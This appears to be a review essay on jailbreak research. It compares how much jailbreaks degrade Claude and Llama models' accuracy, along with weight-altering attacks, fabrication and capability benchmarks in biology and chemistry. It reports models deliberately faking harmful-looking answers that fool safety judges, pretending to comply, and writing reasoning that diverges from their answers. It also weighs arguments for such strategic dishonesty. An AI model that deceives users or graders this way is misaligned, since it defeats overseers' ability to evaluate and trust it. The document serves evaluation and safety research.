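Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in May 2026. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and tested Opus 4.6 both normally and with its reasoning set to maximum. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encode the request, and the other nine use role-play, injected instructions or strings of machine-generated text. Most of the 28 came from people trying to break deployed safeguards, either through Anthropic's bug bounty programme or in government testing teams, and some came from academic papers.

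Like Souly and colleagues, they asked harmless questions that the models had not been made to refuse. They used five multiple-choice tests. WMDP's biology questions mainly require recall, ProtocolQA is about laboratory protocols, and VCT is about virology. CloningScenarios is about copying DNA in many steps, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions that require a lot of reasoning.

The researchers combined each jailbreak with ten ways of asking, such as telling the model to explain its reasoning first or to criticise its own answer, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the baseline. They calculated the loss as the jailbreak tax, except that they divided by all the questions in the test, so a refusal or an unreadable reply counts as a wrong answer.

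The average losses of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning correspond to drops of 20.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The table gives each test's loss as a share of normal accuracy, calculated from the paper's scores and averaged over the 28 jailbreaks.

| Model | WMDP biology | ProtocolQA | VCT | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33.1% |
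| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 7.7% |

The trend is clear on three of the tests and fairly clear on VCT. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 hardly differ at the normal setting, so the final drop to 7.7% came from giving the same model more time to reason, not from a newer model.

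CloningScenarios is the exception, and it accounts for nearly two thirds of the strongest configuration's average loss. Without it, the average loss would be 3.5%. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning scored 97.0% on this test normally and 73.2% under jailbreaks. All the baseline scores on the test are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions. If so, the model went from 32 right answers to about 24, and each question is worth three percentage points. The loss is too large to dismiss as noise, but its exact size is uncertain. An overall average also doesn't show how much the loss varied between tests, since the same model lost nothing on ProtocolQA and a quarter of its accuracy here.

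Guessing makes the weaker models look more robust than they are. On WMDP, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. If random guessing accounts for about 25 points of each score, the model lost about 47% of the accuracy that came from knowledge. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning only from 2.3% to 3.2%. The gap between weak and strong models is therefore probably larger than in the uncorrected figures.

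To see whether jailbreaks harm reasoning more than recall, Zhu and colleagues first estimated how much reasoning each test requires. They compared each non-jailbroken model's score when it answered immediately with its best score when it reasoned first. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. For the stronger models, accuracy generally fell more on tests that need more reasoning, while Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on nearly every test. The evidence is limited because there are only five tests, which also differ in subject and length, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive.

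In a preliminary experiment on longer work, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals did 30 open-ended biology research tasks, using tools and passing parts of the work to other copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and about 35% on average under nine jailbreaks, a loss of 40%, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. The researchers put the same model's loss on the multiple-choice tests at 8% to 15%.

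The 40% could be too high or too low. The researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and one designed for long tasks might reduce accuracy less. But the model often dropped the disguise partway through, which a real monitoring system would have noticed, and keeping the disguise up throughout might have reduced accuracy more. An earlier benchmark of such tasks, AgentHarm (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), found little loss, but it used only one jailbreak, as Nikolić and colleagues point out.

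### Does a stronger model lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in more capable models as in less capable ones, whereas Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller reduction in more capable models. Both findings can be right, because the studies used different models, jailbreaks, tasks and reporting methods.

The two studies' models seem to barely overlap in ability. On the WMDP biology questions used in both, Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest Llama model in the earlier study, normally scored 82.8%, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later one, scored 82.2%. The conditions weren't identical, and WMDP is a crude measure of ability because even the best Claude configuration only reached 89.9%. The tax might stay level up to roughly the ability of these two models and fall beyond it. The Llama models also differed mainly in size, while the Claude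 models differed in training and, in the last step, in how long they reasoned.

The jailbreaks may matter just as much. In some that Nikolić and colleagues used, another model rewrites the request, possibly many times. They told it not to change the question, but a rewrite can still lose or blur something that the answer depends on, and a stronger model can't recover what is missing. In the later study, a fixed template or code produced almost every jailbreak, so the original question could still be recovered, and the stronger models were better at recovering it. When Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three of the models, they found that Opus 4.5 could decode some encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not, and that successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers. Because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encode the question, the average depends heavily on how well a model can decode.

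The best-of-ten rule lowers the reported loss. According to Zhu and colleagues, using a single way of asking would have understated the jailbroken models' ability by several points in most cases. They argue that a determined attacker would also try different ways of asking. That is reasonable, but they chose the best one using the answer key, which an attacker wouldn't have. An attacker could practise on questions with known answers, but the results might not carry over well to the real question, because no single way of asking was best in more than about a fifth of the 840 combinations of model, test and jailbreak. Some of the best-of-ten scores are also partly due to luck, particularly on a test with 33 questions. The same is true of the baseline scores, which cancels part of the effect.

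Neither this rule nor the formulas can explain the large gap between 92% and 7.7%. If anything, counting refusals as wrong answers makes the later study's losses look bigger. Comparing the two figures directly is also misleading, because 92% is the worst result for any jailbreak and 7.7% is an average over 28 jailbreaks.

The tasks probably explain more of the difference. A word problem takes several steps and ends in a number, so one mistake makes the answer wrong. In a multiple-choice test, a model may correct a mistake when its result isn't among the options, and it can always guess. If the later study had used mathematics, its losses might have been greater. But multi-step reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Nikolić and colleagues found that losses were large on easy problems and no larger on hard ones.

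The studies give good evidence that a broad set of jailbreaks reduces accuracy on multiple-choice questions less in recent Claude models than in older ones. They give much weaker evidence about tasks where the model has to produce the whole answer. Researchers could settle the dispute by running Nikolić and colleagues' mathematics problems and jailbreaks on a range of current models, and reporting the results both for one way of asking and for the best of ten.

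### Tests on other developers' models

Zhu and colleagues expect their trend to hold for other companies' models, but they tested only Claude and recommend that others check. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison across another developer's range of models.

The closest evidence on whether stronger models lose less accuracy comes from work with different aims. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) altered the weights of four OpenAI models and found that three kept similar MMLU scores while the fourth did worse. This result concerns retraining rather than disguised prompts, and MMLU largely tests knowledge. Souly and colleagues' experiment tested only GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, so it allows no comparison between stronger and weaker models.

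Other researchers have reused the mathematics test, as in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026), but again on Llama 3.1 70B.

A small test in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) supports the view that some jailbreaks don't make a model's answers worse. The researchers used jailbroken answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a substitute for those of an unsafeguarded model, which they didn't have. If the jailbreak had made the answers worse, they would have underestimated how much the safeguards achieved. They therefore gave the model 20 harmless chemistry tasks, once with the jailbreak and once with a nearly identical prompt that left out the jailbreak's framing. The jailbroken answers were slightly better, but 20 tasks are too few to conclude that the jailbreak helped, and the test covered only one jailbreak on one model. Some of what a jailbreak adds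 to a prompt may be ordinary good prompting, such as a worked example. Both prompts here included the same detailed worked example, so the comparison measured only the effect of the framing.

### How far the results carry over

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the multiple-choice format gave the models clues as well as a chance to guess. Five of the ten ways of asking used two messages, and the second listed the options in plain text even if the jailbreak had encoded the question. A model that had only partly understood the question could still rule out the options that made no sense. Someone with a dangerous question would have to keep it disguised throughout or risk a filter blocking it.

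Outsiders can't fully check these results, which matters because Zhu and colleagues tested their own employer's models. The five multiple-choice tests already existed, and anyone who pays for access can run the models. But the paper leaves out the full text of the jailbreaks, for good reason, and the 30 research tasks and the version of Opus 4.6 without refusals are internal to Anthropic. An independent team could test the general trend with its own jailbreaks, but it couldn't reproduce the 40% loss. Anthropic has also released stronger models since, including Claude Fable 5, so 7.7% may already overstate the loss for its best model.

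The researchers acknowledge that most of their 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the filters Anthropic now uses. Many of the jailbreaks in the average would therefore produce no dangerous answer from the deployed system, so the average is a poor guide to what an attacker would get. The relevant figure is the loss of accuracy from jailbreaks that do get through, and an attacker can choose among those. At least one strong attack reduced accuracy by almost nothing. How often attacks get through also depends on the developer. In July 2026, the *AI Security Leaderboard* found many jailbreaks that worked across a whole field of misuse on two of four leading models, and none on the other two.

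These tests all rely on the assumption that a jailbreak damages a dangerous answer about as much as a harmless one. Zhu and colleagues state this openly, and checking it would require marking dangerous answers against a key. EvilMath comes closest to such a check because the model really does refuse its questions, but they are still arithmetic problems in which only the nouns are alarming. Stand-in questions can show whether a disguise or a role-play disrupts a model's reasoning, but not whether the model would treat a truly dangerous request differently, for instance by giving a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. If it did, the loss of accuracy could be total on the dangerous question even if the loss measured on harmless ones was close to zero.

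## Fabricated and deliberately false answers

A model that gives a wrong answer under a jailbreak may lack the correct information. It may also have the information but fail to give it because the jailbreak garbles the question or interferes with the model's reasoning. If someone has altered the weights, the changes may have damaged the model or trained it to comply with every request, including those it can't fulfill. The model may also deliberately give a false answer despite having the correct information, and it may stop doing so as soon as a request no longer appears dangerous.

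### Ignorance and overloaded reasoning

If a model also gets a question wrong without a jailbreak, the jailbreak didn't cause the error. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the best Claude configuration still missed about one in ten of the WMDP biology questions.

Models also often answer questions when they have no information about the subject. *Behind Harmful Compliance* used part of HalluLens, a benchmark with questions about things that do not exist, to measure how often models invent information. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, invented information for 60.8% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-8B did for 16.0%. Neither model had been jailbroken, so some of the fabrication in a jailbroken answer may be the model's ordinary behaviour.

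A model can also know the answer but fail because of the form in which it has to work. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025), in *All Code, No Thought*, tested models that had to write out their reasoning in ciphered text. A model could translate a cipher into English accurately and still do much worse on mathematics problems when it had to reason in that cipher. A jailbreak that encodes only the question is less demanding, because the model can decode it first and then reason in plain language. This fits the transcripts of Zhu and colleagues, in which models that decoded a question usually answered it correctly.

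### What altering the weights does

The three alterations in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, here called A, B and C, all made the two models comply, but their other effects differed. The table shows the models' scores on the GSM8K word problems and how often the models invented information about things that do not exist.

| Version | Qwen: problems solved | Qwen: invented facts | Llama: problems solved | Llama: invented facts |
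|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.8% | 60.8% | 76.9% | 16.0% |
| A | 74.6% | 96.8% | 2.4% | 98.3% |
| B | 84.7% | 75.5% | 77.0% | 12.5% |
| C | 83.7% | 98.8% | 77.5% | 97.0% |
| C, after training to admit limits | not reported | 78.8% | not reported | 2.0% |

Alteration A did the most damage. Llama could no longer solve grade-school math problems, and its score on a programming test fell from 68.3% to zero. When asked about things that do not exist, it often gave answers that were just confused. Alteration B did not harm either model's math ability, and it made only Qwen more likely to invent facts.

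Damage can't explain the results for C. Those models invented facts almost every time, but they solved about as many word problems as they had before the alteration. When the researchers asked them to assess harmful requests rather than answer them, they still rated the requests as violations of safety policy that a safe assistant should refuse. The alteration changed how the models used their knowledge much more than it changed the knowledge itself. The paper calls this "capability-blind compliance", because the models comply with a request whether or not they can fulfil it.

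The researchers then briefly trained the C models further, rewarding them for admitting when they could not do something. Llama's fabrication rate dropped from 97.0% to 2.0%, well below that of the unaltered model. Qwen's dropped only to 78.8%, still above that of its unaltered version. Neither model went back to refusing. In a separate test, compliance with harmful requests barely changed for Qwen (74.4% to 73.6%) and fell modestly for Llama (80.7% to 75.6%). Fabrication of this kind is therefore a weak safeguard, since whoever alters a model may be able to train much of it away while keeping the model compliant.

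The training apparently did not make the dangerous answers more accurate. When the researchers graded them with BabyBLUE, Mei and colleagues' set of checks, the share of compliant answers that passed fell from 75.5% to 74.0% for Qwen and from 82.4% to 80.6% for Llama. Perhaps inventing facts about imaginary things has little to do with making mistakes about real ones, where the model has some knowledge to draw on. BabyBLUE may also miss the kind of error that the training removed.

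Across the altered versions, between 67% and 82% of compliant answers passed, compared with 84% and 93% for the unaltered models. Altering the weights may not explain the gap, because the unaltered models complied with fewer than a quarter of the requests, and those may have been the easier ones.

All of these results come from two small models, with one training run for each version. The paper also acknowledges that the training settings did not fully match, so some of the damage under A may come from those settings rather than the type of alteration.

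### Telling a lie from a mistake

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways models mislead people, calls a falsehood strategic when a model generates it because it advances an objective. That reason is hard to observe directly, so *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) treats a model's answer to a plain question as its belief, and counts the model as dishonest if it contradicts that belief under pressure.

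For jailbreaks, such a test isn't enough. A model that answers correctly in plain language and wrongly under a jailbreak might be lying, but it might also have misread the disguised question. Task difficulty also makes it hard to tell lies from mistakes. Wu et al. (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, gave harmless prompts to 16 leading models and measured the inconsistency between belief and answer and the bias toward a hidden objective. For most models, both rose as the tasks got harder. Confusion alone could produce the inconsistency, though it shouldn't push the answers consistently toward one objective.

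To show that an answer is deliberately false, researchers need evidence of intent, such as a declared choice, a plan in the model's written reasoning, or a recognisable pattern in its internal computations. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* looked for all three.

### The forced choice

Developers usually want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model can't be all three when it answers a dangerous request, so the researchers told each model to give up exactly one. It could give up helpfulness by refusing, harmlessness by answering truthfully, or honesty by writing an answer that looked harmful but was false or useless. The instructions gave arguments and a worked example for each option. The model reasoned in writing, named its choice and then wrote the answer.

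Because the model states its choice, researchers can tell whether a bad answer is deliberate or the model lacks the knowledge, without testing a dangerous recipe. If a model chose to answer but then refused, they counted the response as a refusal.

Researchers gave more than 80 models a choice between refusing and faking an answer to unambiguously harmful requests from the ClearHarm dataset, and averaged the results over five runs. Many models tended to fake an answer rather than refuse, but others, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2, almost never faked one.

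Models from the same developer sometimes differed greatly. Grok 3 was mostly honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often faked answers. Among Google's Gemini models, newer generations and larger models faked more, but GLM 4.5 Air faked more than the larger GLM 4.5. Across the 41 models in one comparison, the correlation between faking and general ability was only 0.21, which could easily be due to chance.

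The researchers tested three possible explanations and found support for none of them:

- **The stage of training.** They compared five models before and after a stage in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The average rate of faking was 3.0% before and 2.6% after.
- **Written reasoning.** Four Qwen3 models faked 5.5% of the time on average with reasoning switched on and 3.6% with it off. (The paper's prose gives these averages the other way round, but its table of results is clear.) Nearly all the faking with reasoning came from the largest model, which did it 19.4% of the time.
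- **A general tendency to lie.** For nine models, the researchers had scores from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models state falsehoods under pressure. Models that lied more on MASK did not fake more here.

These tests are weak because, with nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. They could have missed a moderate link to general lying. The results do rule out predicting a new model's behaviour from its type with a simple rule such as "reasoning models fake".

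The rates also don't show what share of jailbroken answers are deliberately false. The researchers gave models a list of options that included faking, and an argument for why faking might be wise, which an ordinary jailbreak doesn't do. They wanted to measure which value a model would give up once it had considered all three, not whether it would think of faking unaided.

There is some evidence, which *Strategic Dishonesty* describes as anecdotal, that models pretend to comply without being given the idea. The paper cites reports from a joint evaluation exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 of models that appeared to go along with a jailbreak but gave a safe reply, causing automated graders to score the answer wrongly. It also cites a study in which Claude 3 Opus sometimes decided to pretend to accept a request and then gave unhelpful information. Later researchers have reused the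 paper's answers, but nobody seems to have given the leading models of 2026 the same choice.

### Willingness and ability

A model that never fakes answers without being told to may still be good at it. To measure this ability separately, the researchers told every model to write answers that looked harmful but were deliberately flawed. They removed the refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight judges, including HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT.

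A model that rarely chooses to fake answers can still be good at it. Kimi K2 almost never faked when it had a choice, but when told to, its fakes received the highest average score of any model, 0.946 on a scale from 0 to 1. In general, more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. GPT-5's answers averaged only 0.153, but this is probably a poor measure of its ability, since a model that resists the instruction will also produce unconvincing fakes.

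None of the judges reliably recognised the fake answers. The original Llama Guard came closest, but the researchers attribute this to its general tendency to miss harmful answers. The test contained only fake answers, so a judge that labelled everything harmless would have had a perfect score.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) used newer methods to grade 154 answers from the forced choice that models had declared dishonest, one per request. All the methods ran on Gemini 3 Flash. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of the answers as successful jailbreaks, and JADES counted 79.2%. A judge simply asked for a verdict counted 57.8%, and only slightly fewer, 57.1%, when it could search the web. The paper's own method, SEAV, checks each step of an answer against web sources and then checks whether the steps are in a workable order. It still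 counted 42.2% as successes.

Strictness alone doesn't explain SEAV's lower figure. In a separate test on 137 genuine how-to guides on harmless subjects, SEAV accepted 136, while the simple verdict accepted 64. Some of the simple verdict's 73 rejections may have been because the guides were harmless, so the comparison may understate its ability to recognize genuine instructions.

Some of the 42.2% may not be the judge's mistakes. Wu and colleagues did not independently check that each answer was false, and a model that tries to falsify an answer can fail. *Strategic Dishonesty* provides good evidence of this from mathematics. The researchers picked the UnicornMath problems that each model could solve, gave it the alarming EvilMath versions, and told it to protect the public by answering harmful questions falsely. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, still answered half of them correctly.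 Qwen3-32B answered 143 of 170 correctly.

The models may have ignored the instruction because they saw that the problems were only arithmetic, and they might falsify more thoroughly on a truly dangerous subject. But without an answer key for those subjects, a model's stated intention to falsify an answer is weak evidence that the answer is harmless.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to produce a score, here for dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty* trained its probes on 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same true statement, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but in one it comes after an instruction to pretend to be honest and in the other after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. Since the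 statement is identical, the probe has to rely on the difference the instruction makes to the activations.

The researchers tested whether this worked on new material by applying the probes to the EvilMath answers, which they could check for errors. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's error rates.

| Model | Problems it could solve | Wrong when told to falsify | Wrong answers the probe caught | Correct answers the probe flagged |
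|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 170 | 85 | 84 | 7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 158 | 52 | 41 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 170 | 27 | 25 | 15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 171 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 169 | 4 | 3 | 54 |

The probe worked very well on QwQ-32B but was useless on the smallest model, where only three of the 57 answers it flagged were wrong. Small models may lack a clear internal signal of dishonesty, or the model's four wrong answers out of 169 could be ordinary mistakes, with no dishonesty for the probe to detect. The figures for all the models are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose which layer of the network to read using the same EvilMath problems they tested the probe on.

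The probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers that three 32-billion-parameter models gave to dangerous requests, and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary harmless requests. The two groups of answers differed in both honesty and danger, so the probes could have been detecting either. But when Qwen3-32B complied with dangerous requests without any instruction to fake, its probe scored the answers as honest, which suggests that the probes were detecting dishonesty rather than danger.

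The researchers also added the probe's pattern to QwQ-32B's activations or subtracted it. On EvilMath, this could raise the rate of deliberately wrong answers to 96% or lower it to 5%. Since changing the pattern changes the answers, the pattern isn't merely a by-product of dishonesty.

A probe trained on instructions to be dishonest might detect the instruction rather than the dishonesty. The researchers therefore trained QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to alarming mathematics problems and right answers to ordinary ones, then tested it without instructing it to be dishonest. The model often treated the alarming problems as ordinary arithmetic and solved them correctly. When it did falsify an answer, the probe usually detected the falsehood. The model also began to fake answers to some dangerous requests unlike any in its training.

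The same training on Qwen3-32B exposed a serious weakness in the probe. The model would plan a false answer in its written reasoning and then give the correct one. In one problem, it planned to answer 20 instead of 16, but its final answer was 16. The probe still flagged the response as dishonest because it averages its score over both the reasoning and the answer. A probe can therefore suggest that a model intended to mislead, but it can't establish that the answer is wrong. If the model did the same with a dangerous question, the probe would label an accurate answer as a harmless fake.

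When a model's reasoning is visible, reading it works about as well as using a probe. GPT-5, given the reasoning and answers on EvilMath, matched the probe exactly on QwQ-32B and came close to it on average over eight models. The researchers think this is because the models usually wrote down their intention to deceive. Probes take little compute to run, but they need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as Gemini or Claude.

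The tests may also be easier than real use. Most of the evidence for these probes comes from models that researchers had told or trained to deceive, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) cautions that trained dishonesty may not resemble dishonesty that arises naturally.

### Should a model give false answers?

The case for false answers is that an attacker who is refused knows at once that the attempt failed, whereas someone given a bread recipe that calls for boiling water finds out only when the dough doesn't rise.

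*Strategic Dishonesty* tested this on Qwen3-32B with an automated attack that searches for effective wording. The researchers gave the model 50 dangerous requests, once with an instruction to be safe and honest and once with an instruction to fake its answers. With the second instruction, the attack seemed to succeed almost immediately. The model stopped refusing and HarmBench's classifier scored its answers as harmful, so the search had nothing left to improve. The probe classed 96% of these apparent successes as fakes.

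This result is promising, but it comes from a small experiment with one model and one attack. It also depends on the probe to tell real answers from false ones, and the probe can be wrong. According to the paper, attackers will probably adapt by looking for useful answers, though usefulness is harder to measure than whether the model refused. The paper warns that the protection might be temporary and could give developers a false sense of security.

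Defenders can also mistake fake answers for real ones. A developer may spend weeks fixing a jailbreak that revealed nothing, or conclude that a model that gives fake answers is less safe than one that refuses, even though neither helped the user. If the developer uses a probe to discount fake answers, an error like the one on Qwen3-32B could cause them to miss a genuine leak.

A deliberate mistake in a procedure could also injure the person who follows it, or a bystander. Models also mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused nearly all the EvilMath problems, though they are only school arithmetic. Those refusals were an inconvenience, but if the model had given false answers instead, people with harmless questions would have received wrong numbers without warning. The same mistake with a question about medicine doses could be far more serious.

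Another objection is to the dishonesty itself. The paper's ethics statement accepts that deceiving someone to prevent imminent harm might be justified if only consequences mattered, but argues that transparency should come first, because people can't trust a model that lies when it judges a lie useful. The paper also raises the concern that the habit could spread to other subjects. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, which studied models that had become misaligned through training on bad examples, gives some reason for concern. It describes one model telling customers that a product was healthy despite its belief that the product was under investigation for harmful substances.

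The evidence from training models to falsify answers is mixed. QwQ-32B's accuracy on harmless problems fell only slightly, from 85.7% to 83.1%. Qwen3-32B also kept its ability on harmless mathematics, but its written reasoning no longer reliably matched its answers, which makes the model harder to monitor for any purpose.

A developer can withhold its best help without deceiving anyone. When filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says it tells the user each time, so the user knows why the answer may be worse. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic was less open about another set of safeguards, on requests related to developing advanced AI models. The company described them in the model's system card (its technical safety report) but not in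 the announcement.

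## Error rates by field: biology, chemistry, computer code and fraud

A wrong answer, whether the model made a mistake or falsified it on purpose, hinders people least when they can find the error easily. A programmer can run code and see an error message within seconds. Someone following a laboratory procedure may spend weeks on it before it fails, and may still not know which step caused the failure. A fraudster often doesn't need the text to be true.

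Researchers face the same differences when they measure errors. They can also run code, but for dangerous procedures in biology or chemistry they mostly have to ask models questions about the knowledge required. Most of the resulting figures are for models that nobody had jailbroken. They show roughly how much a model could get right without its safeguards, not counting any accuracy lost through jailbreaking.

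### Biology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory work with viruses, especially working out why an experiment failed. According to SecureBio, the independent evaluator behind the test, VCT has 322 questions, some with images. It focuses on methods with both legitimate and harmful uses but leaves out overtly hazardous material. A model can therefore often answer without a jailbreak, so the test is a reasonable measure of what an unrestricted model knows.

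Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. Four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024, so random guessing would succeed at best about 6% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option test.

Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection AI, which makes open-weight models, compared its new model, Beam, with twelve others, all answering normally. GLM-5.2 did best, scoring 56.4% on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. With so few questions, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so Beam's 52.0% isn't clearly worse.

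The leading closed models score about the same. GPT-5.5 got 52.0% on the full test in April 2026, after OpenAI switched off its biological filters for the evaluators. It refused no questions, so it answered the other 48% wrong. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54% for the next flagship model, again with the filters off but with the model's trained refusals in place. Both models scored higher than every human expert who took the test.

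SecureBio has three similar tests. The models in the table were all answering normally, except that OpenAI had turned off the filters on its own models.

| Test | Subject | Human experts | Best open-weight model | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with viruses | 21.1% | 56.4% | about 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of particular concern | median below 31% | 61.0% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) |
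| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | median below 33% | 59.3% | about 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| World-Class Biology | Knowledge that only a few specialists have | mean below 14% | 47.9% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

On the two middle tests, the experts answered only questions in their own specialism, which should have helped them. World-Class Biology requires models to write their own answers, which a grader compares with a list of required points and relevant errors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, which suggests that a strong model's knowledge doesn't depend on having options to choose from.

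An error rate of 46% on VCT overstates how often the model misjudges individual statements. If a question has six statements and the model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all six right only 53% of the time. On the same assumptions, the experts' score of 21.1% corresponds to judging about 77% of statements correctly. But one bad step can also make a procedure fail, so the strict marking may be closer to what matters for a user who can't spot mistakes.

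A jailbreak would probably lower these scores, but not to the experts' level. On VCT, Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss of 6% for their strongest Claude configuration and 32% for their weakest, which would reduce a score of 54% to about 51% or 37%. This estimate is rough because it applies losses measured on Claude to another company's model.

None of this measures whether someone could do the work. Reflection AI notes that VCT does not test laboratory execution or how much a model improves a person's performance. SecureBio's scientists found GPT-5.6 Sol helpful on technical questions with possible harmful uses, but concluded that it still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

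### When a refusal hides an answer

On the biology tests, a model gets no credit for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. SecureBio therefore also calculates a corrected score based only on the questions the model answered. Claude Opus 4 had a higher corrected score than GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, and those it answered may have been easier than the rest. Reflection AI gives a similar warning about its own corrected scores.

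Some refusals also contain part of the answer. On one computational task related to DNA, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of the time but usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On one stage of a protein-design test, every run included a refusal, yet the model still earned some credit. It said it couldn't help, proposed a safer alternative, and then worked through that alternative in enough detail to meet many of the original criteria. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would have counted all of these responses as safe.

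A person may not need a jailbreak to get an answer. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested the model's safeguards with a set of prompts called BioTIER and found that it refused 66% of the high-risk ones. It gave some reply to the rest, but BioTIER doesn't measure whether a reply is correct.

SecureBio also tested an unsafeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol on a task that involved getting past the checks used by companies that sell synthetic DNA. It did better than any model SecureBio had tested before, and succeeded against one commercial screening program on most attempts. The safeguarded version refused the task, although the model had the ability to do it. SecureBio describes the approach the model found as already known and inconvenient to carry out, so its practical value is doubtful.

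Programs can check some biological work directly. Reflection AI gave its thirteen models ten DNA-design tasks, and a program marked each attempt against four criteria. Beam, answering normally, passed on 82.1% of attempts. It and ten of the other models solved every task at least once in three tries. Anyone with the same program could discard the failed attempts. Passing the checks does not guarantee that a design would work in a laboratory, where a failed attempt is much more expensive than a few minutes of computing.

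### Chemistry

Early results for chemistry were poor. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 30,000 prompts built from about 1,700 chemicals and 500 question templates. Two of its three tasks are yes-or-no questions, one about a substance's hazards and the other about precautions for using it. In the third, the model has to describe a single reaction, and harmless chemicals make up 26% of the cases.

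On the yes-or-no questions, models from the small Llama 2 7B up to GPT-4o did not do significantly better than guessing. Vicuna, another small model, had a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Han and colleagues think this came from a bias toward answering "yes", since Vicuna did badly on the task where it had to describe a reaction. Even a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.67 if that is the right answer to half the questions, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%.

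The third task compares normal and jailbroken answers. Jailbreaks that reworded the request tended to lower answer quality, by varying amounts. But asking a model to reason step by step, which doesn't disguise the request, also lowered quality somewhat. Han and colleagues suggest that when a model lacks the knowledge, more reasoning gives it more chances to make mistakes.

The quality scores are weak evidence. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10 based on accuracy, helpfulness, depth, creativity and other qualities. No chemist checked the scores, and GPT-4o had done little better than chance on simpler questions about the same kind of chemicals. Its scores may reflect how thorough an answer looked more than whether the reaction would work.

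Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the errors. Chemical names are rare in the text that models learn from, because much specialist information is in databases with restricted access. Models also break long names into fragments of about four to six characters, which can obscure the structure the name describes. In a small experiment, GPT-4o became more accurate when it could search the web, though it also failed to finish more often. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a lack of knowledge, which offers little protection against misuse once a model can look things up.

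More recent models do much better, at least on a different test. Reflection AI tested thirteen open-weight models on the chemistry part of WMDP, which has 408 four-option questions. They scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 at the top. If a model picks at random whenever it doesn't have the answer, a score of 78.2% means it answered about 71% of the questions correctly without guessing, and 58.6% means about 45%.

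The models in this test had no opportunity to refuse, because Reflection AI took the label (A, B, C or D) to which a model gave the highest probability as its answer, without asking it to write anything. The results are close to a measure of knowledge without safeguards, even though nobody used a jailbreak. The method may lower scores because it prevents a model from reasoning before it answers. Training data may raise them, since the questions are public and some models may have seen them. Reflection AI compares the scores only with random guessing, not with chemists' scores, so it is hard to tell how impressive they are.

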